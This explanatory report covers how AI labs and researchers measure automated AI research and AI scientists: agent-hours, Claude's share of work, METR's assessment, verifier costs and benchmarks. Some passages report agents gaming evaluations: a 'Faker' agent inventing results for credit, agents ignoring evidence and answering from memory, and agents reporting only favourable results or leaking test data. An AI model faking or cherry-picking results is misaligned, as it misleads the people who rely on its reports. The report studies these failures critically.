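| Spending on inference (running the models) | More than $600 a day for the median researcher and $7,000 at the 90th percentile |
| Experiments per active experimenter | The highest in August since tracking began in January 2025 |
| Success on tasks of different lengths | Generally higher in July than in January |
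| Human interventions | At least one in over half of the successful tasks of 4–8 hours |
| High-level planning | A minimal fraction of the agents' output |

Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, explains that the first figure measures agents' running time, including the time of subagents that other agents start. An eight-hour human day corresponds to 24.8 agent-hours, roughly as if each employee had one agent running day and night. Kahn misread the figure to mean that agents produce more than three days of "research output" for every day that people work.

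Running time shows how quickly work habits changed, because the agents' total was still below the human total before June, but it doesn't measure what the agents achieved. An agent that spends the night on a bug and fails adds as much to the total as one that fixes it in the same time. If a new model did the same tasks twice as fast, the ratio would fall from 3.1 to 1.55 even though the agents had done the same work.

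Comparisons between companies are even harder. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive agents' hours there outnumbered employees' hours by 6 to 1 in August. That ratio is twice OpenAI's, but it covers the whole company, while OpenAI's covers only its research organisation. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) cites the Anthropic study's finding that an agent spends 80 per cent of an interactive session waiting for a person. A company that counted this waiting time would report five times as many hours as one that left it out.

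Spending has a similar weakness, because higher spending may reflect waste as well as useful work. A long, badly written request costs more than a short, clear one. Still, at $600 a day, the median researcher would use about $150,000 of inference in a year of 250 working days, so agents are now part of ordinary work. OpenAI calculates the figure at the prices it charges customers, though, and its own costs may be lower. Its "researchers" also include managers and people who build infrastructure.

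Experiments are closer to actual research, but OpenAI acknowledges that its computing power also grew a great deal, and researchers with more of it would have run more experiments even without agents. Experiments that are easy to launch may also be less valuable on average, since a person who can start one in a minute will try ideas that once didn't seem worth an afternoon.

OpenAI also reports that researchers now post fewer requests in one of its main internal channels for technical help, and that one team has stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. Employees have little reason to stop asking colleagues for help unless the agents' answers usually work. This is therefore better evidence of usefulness than spending on tokens, although it concerns troubleshooting rather than discoveries.

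### Success rates and human help

The success rates come closest to testing the definition. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Without this sorting, the overall average could hide an improvement, because people give better agents harder work.

OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may make the agents look better. Suppose 50 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 30 are unclear. The reported rate would be 50 out of 70, or 71 per cent, but if all the unclear cases were failures, the true rate would be 50 per cent. Difficult research matters most here and probably produces more unclear cases than routine coding, so the error could be largest there.

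The figure on interventions shows how much the intern depends on its supervisor. If agents succeeded at 80 per cent of the 4–8 hour tasks, for instance, they would succeed at less than 40 per cent without help. But OpenAI counts correcting a file name the same as giving a hint that solves the whole problem. King's proposal to grade interventions by scientific importance would distinguish these cases.

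Even a perfect record on those tasks would cover only work that takes up to one working day, while OpenAI's definition includes tasks of a few days. The definition also sets no minimum success rate, so a system that completes only one such task in ten could be said to meet it. In July, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown used a different standard when he told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. OpenAI could have made that comparison systematically by giving the same assignments to agents and human interns.

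OpenAI sorted the text its agents wrote using a list of research activities from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Writing code was the largest category in January and has grown since, as have technical help and the monitoring of experiments. Planning makes up very little of the output, as one would expect from an intern, but its share of the text is a poor measure of how many important decisions the agents make. A decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, and the code for it thousands of lines.

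Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement directly by comparing Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. According to The Next Web, Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026. This test is a better measure of planning than a word count, though choosing a good next step is easier than choosing a good project.

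### From faster tasks to faster progress

OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures, because the tasks that agents can't do become the bottleneck. If coding takes a share c of a project's time and agents make coding s times faster, the whole project becomes 1 / ((1 − c) + c/s) times faster. When coding takes half the time, a tenfold speedup in coding makes the project about 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding would only make it twice as fast.

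Both the share and the size of the gain are open to dispute. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumed that the new code was as good as the old. Every economic model he tried then implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

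People also disagree about how much a researcher's extra output speeds up AI progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require a gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean that people would have to work about 40 times faster, but guesses that about five times would be enough. Two people could therefore accept every figure OpenAI published and still expect very different amounts of AI progress by 2028.

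### Anthropic's measure of who leads the work

Eleven days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that the company will publish its new measures regularly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents them as a way for the public to see how much AI contributes to building its successors. Unlike OpenAI's milestone, the 26 per cent figure does not mark progress towards a target date, and Anthropic's chief executive was calling for a coordinated slowdown when the company published it.

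The scale comes from Epoch AI and runs from AL0, for work without any AI, to AL5, for work that AI does alone. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic applied the scale by collecting about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorting them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. That model placed none of the work at AL5, but more than 90 per cent at the level of collaboration or higher.

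An AI judge can apply the same standard to hundreds of categories every few months, which would be too much work for a human panel. But it may share blind spots with the system it is rating, and switching to a new judge could change the score even if nothing else changed. Anthropic could test for this by having people rate a random sample without seeing Claude's answers.

The rise since February may look steeper than the underlying change was. When most work is already collaborative, moving a quarter of it up one level raises the share that Claude leads from almost nothing to 26 per cent. Each move might be small. For example, a researcher who used to approve every step might now read the result at the end.

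Any share also depends on what counts toward the total. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objects that measures of the "fraction of work done by AIs" ignore how AI changes the work a company does. Suppose a team does 74 units of work, then asks an AI system for another 26 units of charts and side analyses that the team would never have made by hand. AI now leads 26 per cent of the team's work but has taken over none of the original 74 units. METR (2026) faced the same problem in a survey of 349 technical workers. A researcher may now build an elaborate dashboard that was never worth the time before, so METR asked respondents how much more value they created with AI.

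### The criticism that OpenAI graded itself

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and announced the result. The article accepts that the figures are probably accurate, but objects that OpenAI was assessed against its own definition and that no outsider can check the result.

OpenAI can partly answer the objection that it is only trying to impress people, because a company with that aim would have had little reason to do what it did. It published a description of its methods, along with figures that weaken its case, such as those on interventions and the small amount of planning. It warned readers that some of the data were "hard to interpret" before critics did. It also wants governments to require OpenAI and its competitors to publicly track their progress towards self-improvement,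 and Pachocki wants mandatory safety standards that outside auditors could help to enforce.

Still, a description of methods gives outsiders much less than they had when they tested Sakana's kernels, because they could run that code, while OpenAI keeps its agents' sessions private. A disclosure law would help most if it specified what companies must measure, since a company that chooses its own measures can keep choosing flattering ones. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, finds that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

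Outsiders can also set their own tests. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including planning research projects, and marked them by the standards they expect of people. The best models scored 65 per cent on average. The examiners don't sell the models, which answers part of Gear Live's complaint, but Epoch's projects differ from training a frontier model inside OpenAI.

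Gear Live would rather watch what OpenAI releases, because better models arriving faster would settle the question. Releases are a useful check, but they also depend on commercial decisions and on safety measures such as the training pauses of 2026. Companies also have stronger models they haven't released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including recent internal models raised one estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

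That estimate comes from the most thorough outside check so far, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had access to the company's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The rate of improvement is closer to what people want to know than tokens or running time, because it concerns the models that the research produced.

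METR got access on the condition that Anthropic could remove confidential information before publication, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers can therefore see an independent conclusion but not most of the reasons for it. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company.

The assessment also suggests that a company's own estimate can be too low. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic uses such estimates to decide whether its models have reached a level that calls for more caution. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's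 Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The same speed-up can therefore look good or bad for a company depending on what the company is assessing. A high figure helps OpenAI show that it has met a milestone, while a low one helps Anthropic avoid a warning. This can matter even if neither company has skewed its numbers, because honest staff also have to choose between defensible methods.

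Controlled experiments would normally settle such disagreements, but they are getting harder to run. METR (2026) tried to compare how fast software developers work with and without AI. It concluded that the data were unreliable, mainly because more and more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who did take part probably had less to gain from AI, so the experiment would tend to understate its benefit. Some participants also ran several agents at once, so METR could no longer tell how much time they spent on each task.

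## What gets tested and which problems get chosen

METR's trial with software developers ran into trouble because a fair comparison had become hard to arrange. Developers of AI scientists face a similar problem when they choose what their systems should work on. They need a verifier to show that they have met a target, and some verifiers take seconds of computing time while others take months of laboratory work. This gives developers a reason to prefer problems that are quick to check, even when other problems matter more.

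### How the cost of checking steers effort

A fast verifier lets a system make many attempts. Suppose each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success. A team that can check 1,000 proofs in a day is almost certain to find a correct one. A laboratory that needs two months to make and test one battery material gets six attempts a year, and has about a 6 per cent chance of at least one success. Fifty such laboratories together would need the whole year to reach about 95 per cent.

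Developers can also train on the results. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, the verifier marks each attempt, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. This takes a great many marked attempts. A proof checker can supply them overnight, but experiments that need a furnace are too slow to supply as many in that time.

Failed proofs are also more informative than failed experiments. Bisht and colleagues point out that a proof assistant either accepts a result or returns a detailed error message within seconds. For a battery material, a quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for whether the material is stable. Trying to make the material can take months, and someone then has to interpret the result. A wrong sample may mean that the material is impossible to make or only that the recipe was bad.

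Filtering candidates by calculation helps less than one might expect when good materials are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates would work. The calculation passes nine of them, but also 5 per cent of the other 990, or about 50. Only nine of the 59 materials sent to the laboratory work, so researchers spend about 85 per cent of their laboratory time on failures.

Because of these costs, a developer under pressure to show results is likely to choose mathematics or code over batteries. This is an inference, and cost isn't the only consideration. OpenAI prioritizes automated AI research over mathematics, although a proof is easier to check than an improvement to a model. Robin's developers did choose a disease with cheap cell tests, but any laboratory on a budget might have done the same without a target to meet.

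### The McNamara fallacy and the battery example

Bisht and colleagues see this choice of problems as a case of the McNamara fallacy, named after Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary who relied heavily on statistics to run the Vietnam War. An institution that commits the fallacy starts by measuring what is easy to measure. It then disregards whatever it can't quantify, presumes it is unimportant, and finally declares that it doesn't exist.

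They argue that AI makes the fallacy more likely because machine learning works by improving a number and usually needs plenty of data in a convenient format. Researchers who have a powerful tool then look for problems that suit it, which is called technology push. The alternative, demand pull, is to start from what a field needs and build the tool to fit.

The main example is the solid electrolyte, the part of a solid-state battery that carries ions between the electrodes. A good electrolyte has to conduct ions well, stay stable where it touches the electrodes, and be practical to manufacture in large volumes. MatterGen, a program that generates candidate materials, can target whichever property people specify, but it doesn't identify which property is holding the field back. If a team specifies conductivity because it is easy to score, the program can meet that target and still produce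 materials that no factory can make.

Testing conductivity first can still be reasonable, because the test is cheap and a material that conducts badly makes a poor electrolyte whatever its other merits. But it would be a mistake to count every material that passes as a success.

Gaps in the scientific literature add to the problem. Journals mostly publish what worked, so a model trained on them learns little about which recipes fail or which candidates several laboratories have quietly abandoned. Bisht and colleagues cite work by Raccuglia and colleagues (2016), who trained a model on unpublished failed experiments. The model chose better conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds than experienced chemists did. Bisht and colleagues also raise the concern, which they did not test, that AI systems may keep suggesting the families of electrolyte that dominate the literature.

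They also point to GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicted 2.2 million crystal structures. Other researchers had independently made 736 of them by the time the predictions were published. That ratio is weak evidence of how many predictions are wrong, since nobody has tried to make most of them. A review by Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) is more informative. They asked whether the proposed structures were new, could be made with current technology, and would be useful. The overwhelming majority failed on at least one count.

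Synthesizing a material can take months, so some benchmark designers look for a faster way to judge hypotheses. In *Matter to Mechanism* (2026), a benchmark for battery research, a language model compares two hypotheses and picks the one that better addresses the battery's fault, explains the mechanism in more depth and would be more useful to a researcher. It judges every pair twice, with the order swapped, to control for a preference for the first one. This method can score thousands of hypotheses quickly because nobody has to make the material, but it measures how convincing a hypothesis looks to a model.

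### Twelve models with similar hypotheses

Concentrating on familiar problems would do less harm if different AI systems approached them differently. Bisht and colleagues tested whether they do with 12 models, three each from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. They used 50 papers from a workshop on AI for materials discovery and 52 from the journal PLOS Biology.

In the first task, a model read a summary of a paper's experiments and inferred the hypothesis behind them. This task has a definite answer, so different models' answers ought to agree. In the second, a model read the whole paper and proposed one new hypothesis that went beyond it, so varied answers are desirable. Each model answered ten times for every paper and task, which produced 24,480 hypotheses.

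The researchers converted each hypothesis into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They calculated the cosine similarity of pairs of embeddings, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction, and the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. A set of ten hypotheses would have a Vendi score of 1 if they were identical and 10 if they had nothing in common.

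| New hypotheses compared | Materials papers | Biology papers |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity, same model and same paper | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Similarity, models from different companies and same paper | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Similarity, different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Distinct ideas in ten answers from one model | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Distinct ideas in ten answers from ten models | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Distinct ideas in ten answers about ten different papers | 6.5 | 7.4 |

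Asking ten models instead of one therefore added less than one distinct idea. In the first task, where agreement was desirable, the similarity between different companies' models was 0.77 for materials and 0.81 for biology, so the models varied somewhat more when they were free to.

The Vendi score mainly restates the similarities in a form that is easier to picture, so the two measures are not independent evidence. The score is exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix divided by the number of hypotheses. If all pairs among ten hypotheses had a similarity of 0.64, one eigenvalue would be 0.676 and the other nine would be 0.036, giving a score of about 3.8, close to the 3.6 in the table.

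Bisht and colleagues suspect that the cause is preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that human raters like. Raters tend to like what they already believe, so the training would favour the consensus. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it. A test would require comparing the same models before and after preference training.

The instructions may also explain part of the similarity. Every model had to build on a gap in the same paper, and a paper may have only one or two obvious gaps. Ten scientists who read it might also propose similar hypotheses, but the experiment had no human comparison group. It also didn't test whether asking one model for ten deliberately different hypotheses would produce more variety than ten separate requests, as it could. The result still matters for Kitano's plan to generate and test as many hypotheses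 as possible, because the number of distinct ideas would grow more slowly than the number of models.

### Evidence from 41 million papers

Published papers offer some evidence of what scientists choose to study when they use AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), later accepted by Nature, Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which papers used AI, and checked its answers against human experts' answers. It identified about 311,000, or 0.75 per cent of the total.

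Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers and received 4.84 times more citations than those who didn't, but their work covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together. They drew batches of AI papers and of other papers and measured the diameter of the region each batch covered. The median diameter was 4.63 per cent smaller for the AI papers. AI papers also covered a smaller region in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields.

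With this many papers, chance isn't a plausible explanation for the correlation between AI use and productivity. But the correlation doesn't show that AI made anyone more productive, since ambitious or well-funded scientists may be the first to adopt new tools. Hao and colleagues compared scientists who had similar early careers and found that those who used AI were still more productive. This makes the alternative explanation less likely, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish the cause.

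The narrower range of topics is even harder to interpret, because it comes from comparing AI papers with other papers and doesn't show that science as a whole covers fewer topics. If AI papers were added to the research that scientists would have done anyway, the total range could grow. It would shrink only if scientists abandoned other topics for those that suit AI.

In the study, scientists used AI more in areas with abundant data, while a topic's funding priority and earlier impact had almost no relation to AI use. This supports the view that people apply AI to the problems where it works most easily, which may help explain why AI papers cluster. The evidence about grand challenges is only indirect, because most of the study period came before AI agents and the study didn't compare scientists who had a public target with those who had none.

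Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that AI could lead to science in which "we produce more but understand less". They think AI appeals to scientists because it promises to make them more productive and objective by overcoming human shortcomings. Scientists who rely on it may come to believe that they understand more than they do, and may fail to notice a monoculture forming, in which a few methods, questions and viewpoints displace the alternatives. Messeri and Crockett fear that this would make science less innovative and more vulnerable to errors.

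Their article is an argument, and neither the number of papers nor the range of topics measures understanding. Messeri has a related worry that is easier to examine. She told Scientific American that AI is taking over work that junior scientists need to develop their skills. Hao and colleagues found that papers using AI averaged 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 for other papers. But junior scientists who used AI were more likely to go on to lead projects, so the change may hurt those who never join a team more than those who do.

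### Answers that don't depend on the data

Developers also have reasons to prefer quick checks when they test their systems. Many benchmarks compare a final answer with a key, which a computer can do instantly. Bisht and colleagues object that a high score may not reflect the ability the test is meant to measure. They cite Asadi and colleagues (2026), whose models got top scores on chest X-ray questions without seeing the X-rays. They also object that many benchmarks ask for a single prediction, while scientists often work for weeks or months, choosing each question based on the answer to the last one.

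*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested whether agents' correct answers came from the data. It took 18 questions about gene activity in individual cells and edited the data files behind each one. One version kept the evidence for the right answer, another removed it, and a third reversed it so that the data supported a different answer. An agent got full credit only if it answered correctly at first, changed or qualified its answer when the evidence was removed, and followed the evidence when it was reversed.

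Agents using Claude models answered 95 per cent of the questions correctly with the data and 83 per cent without it. By the stricter standard, they scored 41 per cent. In one run, Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1, the gene that identifies the cells lining blood vessels, from the data and then asked which gene identifies those cells. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but gave it as the answer anyway, as "the only option left". The benchmark marked the answer fully correct.

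The agents seem to have relied on what they already knew. When Zhang and Li hid the gene names in ten tasks, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58 to 93 per cent.

Keeping the old answer can be reasonable. A biologist whose data contradicted a well-known fact about PECAM1 would probably suspect a labelling error, but that suspicion earns no credit under the strict measure when the evidence is reversed. Still, an AI scientist that always trusts the textbook over its data will miss any discovery that contradicts the textbook, so it should at least report when the two conflict.

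Reading the agent's working doesn't solve the problem either. Zhang and Li describe two hypothetical agents that do exactly the same work on the original data but would respond differently if the data changed. A judge who sees only the original run has to give both the same mark. Telling them apart requires changing the data and running the agents again, which takes more work than checking an answer against a key.

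The answer key can also be wrong. Zhang and Li found 22 questions in the original benchmark that they could settle by calculating a simple statistic from the supplied data. For four of them, the data did not support the official answer.

### Tests of whole research projects

Some benchmarks ask agents to complete an entire project. In *AstaBench*, Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) describe the study of 57 agents that their colleague Doug Downey discussed with Scientific American. The 70 per cent success rate was the best agents' score on the steps within a project. The paper gives a maximum of 5 per cent for whole projects, while the magazine reported 1 per cent.

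The harder of the study's two sets contains 40 projects in AI and language research. The agent receives a hypothesis, a list of methods to compare and the measurements to make. It must write the code, run the experiment and submit a report with its code and files. An AI judge checks the report, code and files for evidence that the agent met a list of requirements, such as running a statistical test. This tests much more of the research process than grading against an answer key does.

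Partial credit can still reward made-up results. Bragg and colleagues tested an agent called Faker that invents plausible results without running any experiments. It scored 25 per cent on the harder set, for about three cents a project. A simple agent that used OpenAI's o3 model and tried to do the work scored 21 per cent, a difference within the margin of error.

Scores had risen considerably by September 2026. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* that their system scored 81.6 per cent on the harder set. The next entry on the leaderboard, an agent using Claude Opus 4.7, scored 65.5 per cent. Qiushi Engine met every requirement in four of the 40 projects, or 10 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for the best agents in 2025.

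The low completion rate is roughly what scattered mistakes would produce. Projects averaged 12.7 requirements, and the system met 82 per cent of all requirements. If failures were independent of one another, it would complete about 8 per cent of projects (0.82¹²·⁷).

These scores need some caution because Li and colleagues tested their own system and chose its operating mode for each project, although they used the benchmark's official scoring program. The scoring also seems to have changed. The agent Asta Panda scored 68.2 per cent in the 2025 paper but 56.5 per cent on the September 2026 leaderboard, with exactly the same cost per project. If the newer scoring is stricter, agents have improved by more than the difference between the old and new scores.

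In 16 of the 40 projects, Qiushi Engine left out required repeated runs or the accompanying statistics, and in eight it left out required tests that remove one component at a time to see which one matters. Li and colleagues think such work often comes last and gets cut when the system runs out of steps. This work also shows whether a result is a fluke. A developer who wanted only a striking result would have little reason to prioritize it.

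However, a list of requirements can encourage honest reporting. In one project, the system reported that its method was too weak to produce the expected effect. It still scored 94 per cent because the score depended on doing the work, not on getting a positive result. The benchmark does not measure whether a finding is new or important.

Results also vary widely between tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says leading models scored below 20 per cent when they tried to replicate whole astrophysics papers. Newer models would probably do better. Bisht and colleagues note that this test and a similar one using papers from several fields gave contradictory pictures of what agents can do, so at least one must be a poor guide to the general ability to reproduce research.

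### Whether agents revise their beliefs

An agent can finish a project without reasoning well. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 25,000 agent runs in eight areas, from routine molecular simulations to identifying unknown chemicals. It labels the steps in each agent's record as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, then analyses how the steps are connected.

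| Pattern | Share of records |
|---|---|
| The agent gathered evidence and ignored it | 68% |
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
| The agent revised a belief after evidence refuted it | 26% |
| The agent tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

Agents ignored evidence most often in routine work (82 per cent), where this may sometimes be harmless because the procedure is known in advance and they may have had little to revise. But the figure was still 60 per cent in tasks that required them to form and test hypotheses. The agents were also inconsistent in two of those tasks, where their chance of succeeding every time fell below 5 per cent within four to six attempts. An agent that succeeds 55 per cent of the time, for example, has about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding five times in a row.

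Ríos-García and colleagues also compared two kinds of scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5 per cent of the explained variation in success, while the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent. They conclude that developers will have to train models to reason scientifically. Training that rewards only correct answers does not directly encourage such reasoning, because a lucky guess is rewarded as much as an answer reached by careful testing.

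The study used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS, all well behind the best models of late 2026, so its percentages are probably out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also assigned the labels, and another judge might have labeled some cases differently. Whatever the exact figures, two agents can reach the same answer through very different reasoning, and scoring only the answer won't distinguish them.

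Developers can at least make the reasoning easier to inspect. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) reports that having a plan was not enough to make agents revise their beliefs explicitly. It proposes a protocol that requires an agent to link each change of belief to a specific piece of evidence. A reader can then see why the agent changed its mind, although the record doesn't guarantee that the change was right.

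### Leaked data and favourable results

Careless or selective research can also produce a good score. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) examines four flaws in the work of AI scientists. An agent may choose an unsuitable benchmark or let test data leak into training. It may report only the measures that make its method look good, or try many methods and report only the one with the best test result.

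Testing many methods and reporting only the best can show an improvement where none exists. Suppose an agent tries 100 equally good methods, and random error shifts each score with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of the 100 will appear to beat the average by about 2.5 points. If the paper reports only that method, readers will see a gain that disappears when somebody repeats the test on new data.

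The study used a language model to detect the flaws, first from the finished paper alone and then with the agent's logs and code as well:

| Flaw | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leaked data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Picking the best result after testing | 53.5% | 70.0% |

Given only the paper, the detector did little better than chance. Similarly, the reviewers of Sakana's workshop paper did not mention the overlap between its training and test data. Even with the logs and code, the detector was wrong in at least a fifth of cases, so publishing logs and code would help reviewers but wouldn't replace a fresh test.

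People make the same mistakes. Bisht and colleagues cite a survey of 294 papers in 17 fields, in which correcting for leaked data removed the apparent advantage of complex machine-learning methods over simpler ones. But AI scientists can do much more work. If an agent tries 100 methods in an afternoon and reports only one, nobody will know about the rest unless it keeps a record.

### The case for checkable targets

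Supporters of checkable targets can reply that such targets are also harder to game. Most of the failures above occurred where the verifier was weak: an answer key that agents could match from memory, a judge that gave credit for invented results, or reviewers who never saw the code. None of these tricks works against a sound proof checker. A target that relies on expert opinion has its own problems, because experts can be swayed by a good story or a famous name, and they tend to prefer ideas close to their own.

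A sound verifier also makes the agent's reasoning less important. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that scientific knowledge from current agents can't be justified by the process that produced it. A formal proof doesn't need that justification, because checking the proof is enough to justify the result. The theorem is true even if the agent ignored evidence, kept pursuing bad ideas and found the proof by chance on its thousandth attempt.

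This approach worked well in mathematics in 2026, when AI systems settled problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Mathematicians had chosen many of these problems for their importance long before a computer could check the answers, so the preference for checkable problems did not push developers towards trivial ones in this field. Bisht and colleagues don't dispute claims of AI autonomy in mathematics.

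The reply is much weaker for batteries, because no quick check can establish that a material will last for years in a product. Success in mathematics doesn't show that the same methods would work for batteries, or how much attention batteries should get. A society that needs better batteries may reasonably want researchers to spend months on a material that could fail.

Developers could narrow the gap by building better verifiers, such as simulators, which can check thousands of attempts in the time a laboratory needs to check one. Bisht and colleagues recommend training AI scientists on simulations of molecules and other physical systems, and cite evidence that practice in simulators improved models' performance on physics olympiad problems.

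A system trained on a simulator will also learn the simulator's errors. A simulation that leaves out the resistance between the grains of a solid electrolyte will overrate materials that conduct badly in a real battery, and the system will learn to propose them. Developers would therefore have to keep making some of the materials throughout training and use the failures to correct the simulator, which brings back some of the lab work they had hoped to avoid.

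## How much autonomy the systems are given

When a laboratory makes materials to correct a simulator, the developer can let the AI system decide which ones to make and when to stop, or have a person approve those decisions. The choice depends on cost and safety, but also on the goal, because success under several of the public goals for AI scientists includes working without people.

### How autonomy became part of success

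Before today's agents existed, Coley, Eyke and Jensen (2020), in *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part II*, assessed the autonomy of automated chemistry projects with seven questions, such as how broadly people had defined the goal and how the system chose its experiments. They found that the systems generally chose experiments well, but in most projects an expert had specified exactly which number to optimise.

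One reason to want autonomy is economic. Takahashi's *Levels of Autonomy in Science Automation* treats scientific AI as a form of automation, which is useful in proportion to how much human operation and instruction it removes. Autonomy also affects who gets the credit. A company can say that a sufficiently independent AI system made a discovery, which nobody says of a microscope. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* reports that on 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced the first "discovery" in molecular biology by a system of 950 Claude agents. Some people object that new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing set of tools, not from a single discoverer.

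When a goal requires work "without human intervention," every human correction counts against the result. Suppose two systems each complete 100 analyses and get 70 right, but a person then fixes 20 of the second system's mistakes. The second set of results is more accurate, but the first system has a better claim to autonomy. Sakana faced this conflict over a wrong attribution in its workshop paper. Correcting it would have improved the paper, but Sakana could no longer have called the paper entirely AI-generated. Leaving the error in was reasonable for an experiment on what a machine could do alone, but it would be bad practice in ordinary research.

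King's proposal to grade interventions by their scientific importance only partly removes the conflict, because the system would still lose a lot of credit when someone repairs a faulty analysis. That is a fair measure of what the machine did, but it gives a developer who wants a high grade a reason to leave the analysis uncorrected, or to repair it and not record the repair. It is not known how often developers do either. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) recommends keeping all such interventions in the research record, including a reviewer's decision to block an unsafe action.

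### King's six levels

Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, link each stage of research to progressive levels of autonomy. They expect people to remain central to framing problems, judging results and taking responsibility for them. King uses a single scale for the whole process, based on how much people intervene. The examples below apply his definitions to systems described earlier:

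| Level | What the system does | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: None | Calculations and searches that people request | All the scientific work | A statistics program |
| 1: Task | One bounded task | Define the task and interpret the result | AlphaFold |
| 2: Workflow | Several linked tasks, perhaps including hypotheses | Select, approve and pass on information repeatedly | Robin |
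| 3: Closed loop | Chooses and runs experiments and updates a model | Set the question, the available actions and the limits | Adam, A-Lab |
| 4: Research programme | Forms its own questions within a broad field | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points | No clear case |
| 5: Open-ended | Finds important problems and invents concepts and methods | Nothing in the discovery process itself | None |

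Robin is at Level 2 because people ran its experiments and directed much of its data analysis. The A-Lab is at Level 3 because its robots carried out recipes that its software chose, although people picked the target materials. The updated Eve at Chalmers may reach Level 4 because it reportedly identifies promising questions itself, but this can't be confirmed from the university's announcement, which doesn't list the human interventions.

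The AI Scientist is harder to classify. It can turn an idea into a finished paper, which looks like Level 4, but people filtered its ideas, experiments and drafts, which is typical of Level 2. Other scales give higher ratings. Wei and colleagues rate Google's co-scientist as highly as Robin and Coscientist, a chemistry agent that controlled laboratory equipment, even though scientists had to test the Google system's proposals themselves.

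A higher level of autonomy does not mean better science. King notes that a Level 3 system may make an important discovery while a Level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work, and that a supervised system may be preferable when the risks are high. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) likewise warns against assuming that a system that covers more of the workflow can reliably do research alone.

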